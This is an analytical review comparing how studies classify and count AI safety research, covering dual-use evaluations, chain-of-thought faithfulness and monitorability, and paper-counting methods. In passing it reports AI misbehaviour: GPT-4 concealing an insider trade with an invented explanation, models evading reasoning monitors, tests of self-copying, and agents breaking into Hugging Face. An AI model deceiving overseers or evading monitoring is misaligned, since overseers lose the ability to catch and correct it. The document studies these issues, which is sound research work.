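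Another disagreement concerns tests described as "in the wild", which use real conversations or known failures of released systems. Strauss and colleagues object that these tests are backward-looking. Someone has to label every item in advance, so the tests cover only what researchers already know how to measure, and the next model has probably been trained on the data. This is a good criticism of using such tests to discover new harms, but it doesn't make them pre-deployment research, because a collection of things that went wrong for real users is evidence about deployment, even if it is old.

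The general direction of the estimate is still plausible, because a typical benchmark is a fixed set of questions put to a model outside any product, and few outsiders have access to usage records. Even a company's study of its own records can leave out much of the use. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio covered people using Anthropic's app but not businesses using the model through its API. The figure supports the claim that only a minority of testing research concerns deployment, but it is far too rough to show whether companies neglect deployment more than universities do, or whether that share is falling.

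### Whether evaluations advance capability

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can also make AI more capable. Delaney and colleagues mention two ways this might happen. First, an evaluation can give machine-learning researchers a clear benchmark to aim for, which makes progress easier. Second, testers have to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They may train the model further on the task, or build scaffolding, which is software that lets it do things like browse the internet. What they learn may help anyone who wants a better agent.

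Delaney and colleagues take their example from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous forms of autonomy. In that study, Kinniment and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could acquire resources and copy themselves to new computers. This requires planning and persistence, which developers of commercial agents also want. Delaney and colleagues say such work may advance the frontier, but they don't estimate by how much.

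The main reply is that a careful decision about release requires these tests. Without them, a company would have to guess whether its model could help someone build a weapon, or find out only after an accident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies that tie safeguards to evaluation results, and the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for some general-purpose models.

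Good elicitation also makes a test more informative. If a company tests a model without internet access and then releases it with internet access, the company learns little about the product from the result. Attackers may also try harder to get a dangerous answer than a hurried tester did. A company that avoided good elicitation to avoid advancing capability would get reassuring results that it could not trust.

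A company can report a result while keeping the test questions and the scaffolding private, which gives competitors less to work with. But then outsiders can't check whether the test was hard enough, and Delaney and colleagues already worry that companies will write tests their own models can pass. They suggest that companies could pay third parties to develop evaluations, much as they pay auditors, but note that a third party may make its tests easier in order to keep the business. Sharing the details privately with a government institute would arguably handle both the risk of helping competitors and the risk of weak tests better than full secrecy or full publication.

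The argument applies to some evaluations much more than others. A test of autonomous work gives a commercial developer an excellent target, while a test of knowledge about biological weapons gives a poor one because few customers want a model that scores well on it. Tests of tendencies such as deception also set targets, but reducing deception is a good aim, provided the model doesn't just learn to behave well during tests. Studies of deployed use set no obvious target, though a company can learn from them what its customers are trying to do.

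No one in this debate has measured how much a new benchmark affects capability, and doing so would be hard. Developers already have many benchmarks to aim at, so one more may change little. But the first usable test of an ability nobody has yet measured well could matter a good deal.

### A test of AI research as the hard case

*PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025), from OpenAI, tests whether AI agents can reproduce recent machine-learning research. An agent receives one of 20 papers and has to write the code from scratch and run the experiments. OpenAI, with help from the papers' authors, broke the work into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model judges how many the agent has met. The best agent tested in April 2025, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. Researchers with machine-learning training did better than the models on a subset of the papers.

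The paper has a clear safety rationale. If AI systems could do AI research on their own, capabilities might grow faster than anyone could make them safe, and Starace and colleagues suggest that companies could use the benchmark within their frontier safety policies. But a research director thinking of buying an AI agent would also look at the score. A company could cite the same rise from 21% to 60%, measured the same way, as a reason for caution in a risk report and as a selling point in a launch announcement.

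Delaney and colleagues could count *PaperBench* as a test of a dangerous capability. Under Strauss and colleagues' scheme, it counts as testing regardless of its safety rationale. The categories in *Whose Safety?* cover dangerous-capability evaluations, but a classifier given only the title and abstract might well label the paper general machine learning. It is unclear how RAFT's rule would apply, since a company that hopes to automate research would want such a test even if it did not fear the consequences.

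Whether a benchmark counts as safety research can depend heavily on how it is presented. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, gives models realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the results with human work without knowing which is which. OpenAI presents it mainly as a measure of economic value. Like *PaperBench*, it tests whether AI can do skilled work that people now do. There is some reason to treat *PaperBench* differently, because automating AI research is more worrying than automating other work, since it could speed up everything else. But a reviewer who went by stated subject would count a benchmark like *GDPval* as safety research if the paper added a short discussion of safety policies.

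A stricter rule would classify a benchmark by what a developer is supposed to do with the score. *PaperBench* sets no result at which a company would have to delay a release or add safeguards, so by itself it measures a capability relevant to safety. A company turns it into a safety evaluation by stating in advance what score would change its plans and then reporting the result. Reviewers could give the benchmark its own label and count that later use as the safety work. But companies often report such uses only in system cards, the documents they release alongside a model, so a review that collects only papers would include the benchmark but miss how the company used it.

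## Studies of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful

Researchers write about a model's chain of thought for different reasons, and a reviewer can't tell which one applies from the phrase in a title. Some use written reasoning to get better answers. Others measure whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer, or try to keep it readable so that people or other AI systems can supervise the model.

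Research that uses written reasoning to raise performance is capability research. Models usually answer hard questions better if they first reason step by step, and researchers have tried to improve the answers further by having models plan first, explore several lines of thought or debate each other. Companies now also train reasoning models to think at length before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that written reasoning puts more of a model's computation into natural language, so this capability work also gave safety researchers something to read. A paper about raising test scores is still capability research, even if it has this useful side effect.

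### Altering the reasoning and watching the answer

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters relied on what it wrote. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, and the researchers took 100 samples of its reasoning for each question. They then interfered with the text in four ways:

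- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately.
- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
- They had a language model reword the beginning of the reasoning.
- They replaced all the reasoning with rows of dots.

In one multiple-choice question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model continued from the mistake and calculated 6%, which was not an option, then chose 4.67%, so it was evidently using its written reasoning. If it had still answered 7.2%, the reasoning might have been post-hoc, meaning that the model had settled on the answer before writing the explanation.

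Lanham and colleagues scored the cutting test by plotting how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the reasoning it had seen, then measuring the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer, and higher scores mean that the model relied more on the reasoning. They used the same score for the test in which they added mistakes to the reasoning.

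| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score after cutting | Score after mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three collections of science questions. How much the model relied on its reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. On the logic questions, reasoning added only about one percentage point of accuracy, yet the model relied on it more there than for any other collection except algebra. A reviewer therefore can't treat a faithfulness score as a measure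 of performance.

Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning hardly changed it. The benefit of reasoning therefore didn't seem to come only from extra computing time, or from information hidden in the choice of words.

Larger models often relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight collections, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models also relied less on their reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues conclude that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

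These tests can show that a model's answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning, but they can't confirm that the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real process. Even if an answer depends on every line of a written calculation, the text could leave out that the model picked that calculation to please the user.

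Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the rewording test. Lanham and colleagues reasoned that if rewording makes a model perform worse, the original wording may have carried hidden information, which would suggest unfaithfulness. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of reasoning in different languages, treats rewording as damage to the reasoning, so it counts a changed answer as evidence of faithfulness because it shows that the model was relying on that reasoning. The study's paraphrases changed much of the reasoning despite instructions to keep the meaning, and they changed the answer in 16% of cases, compared with 8% for inserted mistakes.

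Other researchers leave the reasoning alone and add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the suggestion, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates this method from tests that alter the reasoning. It also cites a warning that scores from those tests may partly reflect a model's preference for certain answer labels.

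### Breaking questions into parts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to improve faithfulness as well as measure it in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Most of them also worked at Anthropic, and several co-wrote the Lanham paper.

One of the researchers' questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In their main method, the model splits this into two smaller questions about when each band formed. It answers each in a fresh context where it can't see the original question, then uses the two dates, 1996 and 2004, to reach a conclusion. A misleading hint in the original question shouldn't affect the dates, because the model doesn't see the hint when it produces them. In a simpler version, the model writes and answers all the smaller questions in a single context.

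The researchers compared both versions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on 1,200 questions.

| | Ordinary reasoning | Smaller questions, one context | Smaller questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

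Separate contexts gave the best result on both tests of faithfulness. The single-context version is harder to compare with ordinary reasoning, because the model relied more on its reasoning but also followed the user's suggestion more often. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank it above ordinary reasoning by averaging their measures, although they don't claim to know how much each measure should count.

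Whether this work is dual-use depends on the baseline. Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary reasoning, but raised it by 2.1 points compared with giving the model some worked examples and asking for an answer directly. Ordinary reasoning is the fairer baseline, since a developer who cared only about accuracy would use it. Against that baseline, the method improves faithfulness but somewhat reduces capability, so it would satisfy even the strict effect test.

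### From faithfulness to monitorability

Company researchers have since become more interested in monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. The monitor is usually another AI system that flags suspicious reasoning so that the developer can block the model's action or investigate. Incomplete reasoning can still be useful for this. If a model writes that it is about to sabotage a task, the monitor can flag it even if the model leaves out some of its reasons.

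Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, explain why the reasoning should often contain such evidence. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each word. It can return to the lower layers only through text that the model writes and then reads, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to go through the text. On easier tasks, a model may tend to write out its reasoning without needing to.

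Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. A model's written reasoning may drift away from readable English if training rewards only correct answers, and the model may learn to leave things out if it is rewarded for reasoning that looks good. New designs might also allow long reasoning without any text. They report no experiments, but ask companies to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They treat faithfulness tests as only a proxy for monitorability, partly because most tests use simple questions and don't separate reasoning that a model needs from reasoning it writes out of habit.

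*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposed two scores for a model's written reasoning. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether it contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades both from 0 to 4, only on difficult questions that the tested model answered correctly. The researchers checked the grader by damaging good reasoning, for example by encoding it or deleting an important step, and the scores fell as expected.

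Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged 97% or more for legibility and 95% or more for coverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading. Emmons and colleagues repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash to check for favouritism, but that is a weak check because both graders come from the same family. They don't claim to measure faithfulness or to test models that are trying to avoid detection.

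*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced a larger set of tests in December 2025. OpenAI later released data and code for the tests and added results to the system cards of models from o3 to GPT-5.4, much as Korbak and colleagues had recommended.

The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, were worse. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. According to the passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, this means Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that models of this class could sometimes evade monitoring, mostly in tests where it told them to. The company still describes preserving monitorability as a core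 goal of its research.

These results are compatible with the high scores from Google DeepMind. Emmons and colleagues tested different models and asked whether a person could follow a correct solution, while OpenAI looked for evidence of misbehaviour. A model could explain a chemistry problem perfectly and still not write down why it broke a rule.

The cause of the decrease is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts Fortune spoke to mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They were less worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

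Some researchers are trying to improve monitorability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that largely restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because training had compressed the text or penalised whatever a monitor caught. The method also helped monitors predict the safety behaviour of models without such damage on three benchmarks. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three training methods on models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, using three other models as monitors. This is safety research even though it trains models, because the researchers judge success by what a monitor can detect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) supports treating capability and monitorability as separate goals. It reports that monitorability can fall as capability rises, and that ordinary training on problems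 with checkable answers doesn't directly reward monitorability.

### Where the category schemes put these papers

Delaney and colleagues discuss faithfulness under honest AI, a category with 3 papers, and cite Lanham and Radhakrishnan there. If they counted both, those are two of the three. Mechanistic interpretability has 19 papers. They say it could also help check whether a model is honest, but they list it separately because people usually discuss it on its own. The difference between 3 and 19 is therefore partly a result of convention.

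Strauss and colleagues have no category for honesty, and three of their definitions could cover the same paper. The table applies both schemes to Lanham's paper, using judgments inferred from the written definitions rather than the reviewers' recorded decisions.

| Category | Why the paper fits | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues: honest AI | It asks whether a model communicates its reasoning accurately | It doesn't test for intent to deceive |
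| Delaney and colleagues: mechanistic interpretability | It tries to learn how a model reaches an answer | It never looks inside the model |
| Strauss and colleagues: interpretability and transparency | It concerns explanations of a model's decisions | It tests explanations and doesn't supply new ones |
| Strauss and colleagues: alignment | Unfaithful reasoning could hide deception, which this category covers | None of the experiments involve deception |
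| Strauss and colleagues: testing and evaluation | It assesses a model's behaviour and flaws | No obvious reason |

Under the second scheme, the paper seems to fit best in testing and evaluation, but a language model could reasonably label it interpretability because of the word "explanation". Under the scheme in *Whose Safety?*, it would probably count as safety research, because that class includes interpreting highly capable systems.

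Strauss and colleagues might never have categorized Lanham's paper, because its title and abstract contain none of the keywords from their first screen. Radhakrishnan's paper would pass that screen because its abstract mentions "safety". One word could therefore lead to opposite results for two papers that overlapping teams released together and that use some of the same tests.

Newer work is even harder to classify. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps of the reasoning, as Lanham did, but also examines the model's internal states. It could go under either honest AI or mechanistic interpretability in the IAPS scheme, which allows only one label.

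Research on monitors arguably belongs in another IAPS category, control, because a monitor can block a harmful action even if the model is misaligned. A reviewer updating the IAPS count could put this research under control, which is empty, or under honest AI. The OpenAI paper on easily checked solutions, which IAPS put under human feedback, is another borderline case.

### Explanations for users or evidence for supervisors

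Companies have commercial reasons to study faithfulness. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis wants to know the reasoning behind it, and Lanham and colleagues use medicine as an example of why explanations matter. Delaney and colleagues expect honest AI to improve a company's reputation and open new markets. A reviewer could reasonably see this research as work to make a product more trustworthy.

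A supervisor instead reads a model's stated reasoning for evidence of what the model intends to do. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and made a profitable trade on inside information. When its manager asked about the trade, the model reasoned that it shouldn't admit using inside information and invented another explanation. That explanation would have misled a customer, but a supervisor who read the reasoning would have seen that the model intended to hide the real basis for the trade.

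Korbak and colleagues warn that if companies show users the full reasoning, they may come under pressure to train it to look safe and avoid legal or reputational trouble, which would make it more pleasant to read but less useful for catching misbehaviour. Work on making reasoning look acceptable to customers therefore shouldn't count as work on preserving it for supervision, even if both are described as making reasoning "transparent".

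The outcome a study measures is usually the best guide to whether it counts as safety research. A study of whether users trust an answer more after reading the reasoning is probably about the product, while a study of whether a monitor catches more misbehaviour is about supervision. Lanham's and Radhakrishnan's tests fall between the two, because a doctor using a model and a person supervising it would both want to know if it ignores its stated reasons.

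For such papers, a reviewer can look at what the researchers were willing to give up. Radhakrishnan and colleagues accepted lower accuracy, and Lanham and colleagues suggested using less capable models. A company interested only in sales would have little reason to recommend either. The reference list can also help. Lanham's paper cites a 2022 post in which she proposed supervising written reasoning as a direction for alignment research. That citation is good evidence of a safety motive, and someone who read only the abstract would miss it.

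The Google DeepMind paper is harder to classify because its scores can look like a measure of customer service. They depend on what the user could follow, and reasoning in a language other than the user's loses points for legibility. The paper should still count as safety research, because Emmons and colleagues scored the models' internal reasoning instead of the summaries written for users, and they want developers to use the scores as an early warning that monitoring is becoming less reliable. Scores for the summaries alone would be much weaker evidence about supervision, because a clear summary can leave out whatever a supervisor most needs to see.

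## Which documents are counted, and for which company

Reviewers have to find a paper on dual-use work or faithfulness before they can dispute whether it counts as safety research. Delaney and colleagues searched the three companies' websites by going through posts by hand and following links to research. For arXiv, they wrote a program to collect papers whose titles contained certain terms related to safe AI development and whose first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They then checked the program's results by hand.

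Unless a company linked to a paper on its website, the paper needed both the right words in its title and the right first author. The search therefore works best for a company whose website lists everything its researchers write.

### A fault in the code

IAPS released its review on 12 September 2024 with 61 papers. On 25 September it finalised a corrected version with 80, because faulty code had excluded relevant arXiv papers. The companies, the period and the definition of safe AI development stayed the same, so the difference between the two counts shows how much the search affected the total.

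| Area | 12 September | 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 0 | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0 |
| Control | 0 | 0 |
| The other eight areas together | 61 | 78 |
| **Total** | **61** | **80** |

In the corrected version, the smallest of the other eight areas are power-seeking (3 papers), honest AI (3), safety by design (2) and model organisms (1). The correction restored missing papers, so the two areas still empty after it would have been empty before it too.

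The fault had hidden 19 of the 80 papers (24%). It also made it look as if the companies had ignored unlearning, although Google DeepMind had recently run a competition for new unlearning techniques that more than a thousand teams entered.

Losing a quarter of the papers does little harm to a large area. If each paper independently had a 24% chance of being lost, an area with ten papers would almost never look empty, but an area with two would look empty about 6% of the time, and an area with one 24% of the time. Five of the eleven areas in the corrected version have one to three papers, so their exact order means very little.

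A copy of the summary page by Delaney and colleagues on the IAPS website, stored in November 2024, still gave the old total of 61 papers, although Stein-Perlman's post from October gave the corrected total of 80. Someone who compared the two could easily mistake the effect of a repaired program for a change in what companies publish. A commenter on the post asked for a flowchart of how the team had collected its papers, as in other scoping reviews. A flowchart that showed how many papers remained after each step would make a sudden loss easier to notice.

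### The missing interpretability papers

Missing papers are easier to correct for when they are missing at random than when they are concentrated in one subject. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, Arthur Conmy estimated that the data lacked about half of Google DeepMind's output on mechanistic interpretability from the period. He commented after the code fault was corrected, so that fault doesn't explain the omissions.

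Conmy listed three papers. *The Hydra Effect* studies how the rest of a language model compensates when researchers disable one of its layers. The other two improve sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. He added two blog posts by DeepMind's interpretability team, a progress update and an attempt to work out how models recall facts. He thought the review had defined its human-feedback category very broadly, so he also named two papers that would count as interpretability under an equally broad definition.

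Oscar Delaney replied that most of these papers had come up in neither search. This is plausible, because none of the first three titles contains "interpretability", "safety" or "alignment". A researcher in the field would recognise "sparse autoencoders" as interpretability work, but a search for general safety terms would not match it.

Adding the three papers would raise interpretability from 19 of 80 papers (24%) to 22 of 83 (27%). Adding all seven items would raise it to 26 of 87 (30%) and lower human feedback from 39% to 36%. The order of the two largest categories would not change. The figures for DeepMind alone are much less certain, because its interpretability count would roughly double if Conmy's estimate is right.

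Delaney declined to add the papers, saying that this would be ad hoc and inconsistent between the companies. Conmy worked at DeepMind and knew its papers well, and nobody had supplied a similar list for OpenAI or Anthropic. If the reviewers had accepted his list, DeepMind's count would have risen partly because one of its employees had read the post.

This is a good reason not to add papers one at a time, but it doesn't make the original comparison fair, because the same search can suit one company's habits better than another's. A reviewer could instead use the omitted papers to find missing search terms, such as "sparse autoencoder", and run the expanded search for all three companies. Publishing both the old and new totals would show how much the new terms changed the counts.

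Other searches miss different companies. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* relied heavily on arXiv, and its compiler found after a reader's suggestion that it lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, the website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. It also contained nothing from Distill, an online journal that published early interpretability research. The reader, a former member of the Transformer Circuits team, added that the arXiv copies of the team's papers had almost no citations and that the web versions contained many extra results. A review that weighted papers by the citations of their arXiv copies would badly underrate this work even if it found every paper.

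### Why Melting Pot was not in the data

The IAPS data included neither version of DeepMind's Melting Pot tests, for different reasons. The original version was published in 2021, before the review's period began. *Melting Pot 2.0* appeared within the period, but its title contained none of the search terms and DeepMind's website didn't link to it. The search also missed papers on norms and cooperation between agents. Delaney and colleagues note that DeepMind employees had contributed to these papers.

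A better search might still have left the multi-agent safety category empty. The reviewers say they found no papers in scope specifically about multi-agent safety, only papers about interactions between agents in general. DeepMind's game theory and multi-agent team doesn't describe its work in terms of safety or large-scale risks, so a reviewer could find *Melting Pot 2.0* and still reject it under the inclusion rule. Accepting it would raise multi-agent safety from 0 of 80 papers to 1 of 81.

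As further evidence of companies' interest in the subject, Delaney and colleagues note that two senior figures, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports related research. DeepMind's team is better evidence than the board seats, because a person can sit on a nonprofit's board even if their company does no research on the subject.

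### Whose paper is it?

Once a reviewer has found a paper, its authors' affiliations determine which company gets credit. The table applies three rules to hypothetical papers that have ten authors each and that the company has not put on its website.

| Invented paper | First author | Any author | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author at the company, nine at universities | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| First author at a university, nine at the company | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
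| First author and four others at the company, five at universities | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first-author rule can give a company full credit for a paper to which it contributed one person and none for a paper to which it contributed nine. In machine learning the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, so the rule reasonably identifies who led a project. But it is a poor measure of what a company contributed by supervising a student or giving outsiders access to its models. IAPS softens the rule by counting any relevant paper on a company's website, but this makes credit depend partly on how well the company maintains the site.

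Counting a paper for every company with an author on it avoids these omissions but produces duplicates. The position paper on monitorability by Korbak and colleagues, for example, has authors at four AI companies, so it would count once for each company and four times in the combined total.

A commenter noticed another effect of the tilt towards DeepMind in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. The database included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers more robust, but not a paper on common corruptions by the same first author from the same year. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the list for 2019. The commenter said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

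In the data of Strauss and colleagues, fractional counting reduces the companies' safety papers by 33%, from 383 to 255, and the universities' by 45%, from 795 to 438. The companies' share of the safety papers therefore rises from 33% to 37%. This slightly strengthens the case that companies dominate safety research, even though their total is lower.

Safety makes up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers than of the universities' under either counting rule. The shares are 17% and 12% with fractional counting, and 15% and 12% without it. The rows that Strauss and colleagues label "All Generative AI" evidently leave out the safety papers, since they match the totals given elsewhere only when the safety rows are added. Dividing the companies' safety count of 255 by the labelled total of 1,272 would therefore wrongly put their share at 20%.

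Fractional counting also needs a rule for authors with two affiliations. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to one institution, choosing one they are studying where possible. Someone who worked at both DeepMind and a university outside the sample would count entirely for DeepMind. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but gives the studied institutions too much credit for researchers with joint posts.

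For a funder who wants to know whether a company is involved in an area at all, the most useful rule is to count every paper with at least one author from that company, provided the reviewer counts each paper only once in the overall total. Fractional counting is better for comparing how much work companies do. Neither rule measures how much each author did, because Strauss and colleagues give every co-author equal weight.

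### Google Brain and Meta

"Google DeepMind" refers to different groups in the two reviews. Google owned two large AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, until it merged them in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues count only DeepMind before that date and the merged company afterwards. Their data therefore omit Brain's safety research from the first 15 months of a 31-month period, unless a paper appeared on DeepMind's website or had a first author at DeepMind. The number of DeepMind papers could rise after the merger because the company had more staff, even if no one did more safety research.

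Strauss and colleagues avoid that break by combining "Google" and "DeepMind" throughout, but the combined company also includes parts of Google that never belonged to either AI group. For example, one of the four papers on moderation and filtering in their database is about using language models to review adverts for Google Ads. Their rule would credit Google's share of it to Google DeepMind. They attribute 969 generative AI papers to the combined company after adjustment, compared with 64 for OpenAI, and some of that lead comes from treating all of Google as one AI developer.

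IAPS left Meta out because it limited its review to the leading developers of advanced AI, which it identified using evidence such as the largest known training runs, citations and chatbot quality. It acknowledges that Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google would qualify by some of these criteria. The results therefore don't cover Meta's safety publications, and a gap in the three companies' research may not exist across the industry.

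Strauss and colleagues include Meta but probably undercount its papers, as they acknowledge, because they didn't collect any from its website. After adjustment, they count 64 generative AI papers from Meta, the same number as from OpenAI. They count 369 from Microsoft, although they didn't collect papers from Microsoft's website either. Missing papers don't necessarily lower a company's average citations per paper, which is 196 for Meta and 32 for Microsoft. If the database mainly lacked Meta's rarely cited papers, adding them would raise its paper count and lower its average.

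Including papers from company websites can greatly change a company's count. A review based only on OpenAlex would have credited Anthropic with no papers, while Strauss and colleagues, who included papers from company websites, credit it with 62. They used the website papers that IAPS had found for Anthropic and OpenAI but left out those for DeepMind, so they searched some companies more thoroughly than others.

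### What counts as a paper

Conmy considered the two DeepMind blog posts comparable in quality to Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", which IAPS had included. Delaney replied that Anthropic's website linked to the updates as a "paper" and that he preferred to let each company decide what it calls a paper, even if DeepMind sets a higher bar. Using the companies' labels saves the reviewer from judging many borderline documents, but it also lets a company increase its count by changing the labels on its website.

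Strauss and colleagues use a broader rule, but only for Anthropic and OpenAI. They count those companies' research blog posts, but not system cards, product promotions or posts that merely repeat a paper. For the other companies, they count standard research outputs from OpenAlex, such as articles, book chapters and preprints. A short experiment could therefore count as research if OpenAI described it on its blog, but not if DeepMind did the same.

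*Whose Safety?* has the strictest rule, counting only papers from the main programme of its ten conferences. This makes company and university papers more comparable, because reviewers at the same conferences accepted both.

| Document | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | In, if either search finds it | In, if the database or scraped data include it | Out, unless a conference accepts it |
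| Research blog post | In, if the company calls it a paper | In for Anthropic and OpenAI | Out |
| System card | Out, unless the company calls it a paper | Out | Out |
| Incident report | Depends on the company's label | Unclear | Out |

The entries assume that the document is about safety in the reviewer's sense.

There are good reasons to leave out system cards. A company publishes one because it is releasing a product, and a single card may contain dozens of tests, many of them repeated from the previous model. Counting the card as one paper would understate the work, while counting every test would reward companies for releasing models often. But some dangerous-capability evaluations and monitorability results appear only in system cards. Strauss and colleagues don't count the cards, but they do cite them as evidence that companies recognise the risk of persuasion without providing matching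 safeguards.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, is harder to classify. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The subject fits the IAPS definition well, because the accident happened during testing and one like it could cause large-scale harm. A reviewer following IAPS would still have to check whether OpenAI called the document a paper. If it qualified, it could be the first entry under multi-agent safety, because many agents were involved.

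Under the rules of Strauss and colleagues, the report resembles a research post because it investigates how models behaved, but it also resembles a system card because it is a company's official account of its own system. Excluding it would be awkward because they complain that companies keep safety incident reports to themselves, and a company that published one would get no credit for doing what they ask.

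A reviewer could include any document that describes a method and reports safety results not available elsewhere, whatever the company labels it. The incident report and DeepMind's interpretability posts would probably qualify, as would a system card with a new experiment, but an announcement that summarises a paper would not. This takes more reading than accepting the companies' labels, and documents of very different lengths would still count equally. Separate totals for papers, posts, system cards and incident reports would at least avoid adding a long system card to the same total as a two-page update.

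### Research that companies don't publish

A search can't find work that a company keeps private. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why safety research might stay unpublished. Competitors could use a method that also makes models more capable, and foreign governments could use results with military or intelligence value. Researchers may also not want to spend time writing a paper.

These reasons affect some areas more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some robustness research, and they suspect that companies will keep some work on honest AI private because it makes products more useful. Published papers may therefore exaggerate interpretability's share of companies' safety research. The reviewers' analysis of incentives helps to predict the direction of this bias, but it doesn't show how much research is unpublished.

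The most specific evidence of restrictions concerns Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the Financial Times had reported a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and that it had become harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

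Both articles depend on the same original report, so they aren't independent evidence. If the account is accurate, the restrictions could affect safety research for two reasons. A paper on how to jailbreak Gemini, Google's chatbot, might expose a weakness, and a paper on how to make it more truthful might help a competitor. Neither article says how many safety papers DeepMind delayed or stopped.

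An embargo and a stricter review would also have different effects on a count. An embargo delays papers, so the yearly total would fall when it began and recover once the delayed papers started to appear. A six-month embargo could remove about half of the affected papers from the first year's count, even if researchers wrote as many as before. Papers that fail a stricter review may never appear. Someone counting papers can't tell from a single low year whether an embargo or a stricter review caused the drop.

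Strauss and colleagues found that publications on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They list deliberate restriction for competitive reasons and DeepMind's move from pure research towards the Gemini product as possible causes. But publications also fell notably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. DeepMind's publication rules can't explain those declines, so part of the overall fall may have a wider cause, such as gaps in the database for recent papers.

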